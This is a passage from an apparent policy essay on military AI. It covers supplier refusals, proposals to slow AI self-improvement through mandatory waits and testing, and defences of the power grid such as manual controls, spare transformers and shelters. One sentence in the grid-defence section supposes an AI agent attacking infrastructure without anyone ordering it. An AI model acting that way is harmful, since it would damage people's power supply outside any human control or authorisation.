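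A refusal by one company stops a project only if no other company can do the work. If each of eight suppliers had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all eight refuse would be less than 0.4%. An army could also use a downloadable model without asking anyone. Refusal can still delay a project and draw publicity, and companies know better than most buyers how their models fail. But Anthropic's two limits would not have ruled out a cyberattack on a foreign power grid, even if every supplier had insisted on them.

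### Slowing self-improvement

Some people inside the AI companies want to slow the process that produces these abilities. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law requiring frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit resident evaluators. Under his proposal, the government could block dangerous training runs, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

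The wait would slow development a little at first and much more later. In the earlier example, in which each generation of AI takes half as long to build as the last, a three-month wait between generations would stretch the first ten from just under 24 months to about 51. The wait would lengthen a 12-month generation by a quarter, but once generations take only weeks to build, most of the time would be spent waiting. A company could weaken the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as "much stronger".

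A common objection is that rivals will not wait. AISI found that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best private ones in hacking, so a single 90-day wait could use up much of an American lead. Abiri argues that short leads are a reason to keep safety rules, because it makes no sense to give up lasting rules for an advantage that disappears within months. His argument is strongest against scrapping testing and oversight altogether, and less persuasive to a government that thinks those few months could decide a war.

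David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that established companies want rules that newcomers cannot afford. It has some merit for compulsory assessments, which take a larger share of a small company's budget, though the plan is aimed at frontier laboratories. It does not fit the wait well, because waiting would set back the leading company most.

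A law limiting AI companies would not automatically apply to classified work. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt is implausible because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped. The Pentagon gets its frontier models from companies, so slowing the companies would also slow the military's progress. But Amodei's proposed wait concerns using a model to build its successor. The military could still use that model for hacking during the wait, unless another part of the law prevented it.

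### Defences that need no agreement

Utilities and governments can reduce the damage from an attack without knowing who might launch it or persuading a rival to hold back. Their defences also work against an AI agent that nobody ordered to attack, and many help after storms and accidents.

Manual operation limited both Ukrainian blackouts. In 2019 the US Congress set up a pilot programme to examine whether analogue or manual controls could protect the most critical parts of the grid. Such controls need people to operate them, and a company that has dismissed its field staff cannot rehire them during a blackout. If a crew needs an hour for each substation, including travel, 20 crews would take 15 hours to cover 300 substations, and 100 crews would take three.

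Spare transformers shorten the blackouts that manual operation cannot fix. In a 2012 exercise, American engineers moved three specially designed transformers by road from St Louis to Houston and had them working within a week. If a large transformer costs $10 million, 50 spares cost $500 million. If they halved the damage from a $100 billion attack, they would be worth buying even with only a 1% chance of such an attack during their lifetime. But transformers vary in voltage and design, so a stockpile has to match the equipment it might replace. Spares also don't help if intruders leave the equipment intact and keep disrupting the restart.

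Physical defences work best for fixed sites. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around many of its transformers. These shelters can stop drones but not a direct hit by a large missile. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each, far less than the long-range drones they target but several times as much as an FPV drone. Defending a substation is therefore much cheaper than defending everyone on a street.

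People threatened by their own government cannot rely on these defences, because the government controls them. They are safer if the government has less data about them. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population registry, which the German occupiers were using to find Jews, but the fire destroyed only about 15% of the records. Deleting such records before a hostile government takes power would be far more effective, although states need some of them to pay pensions and run elections.
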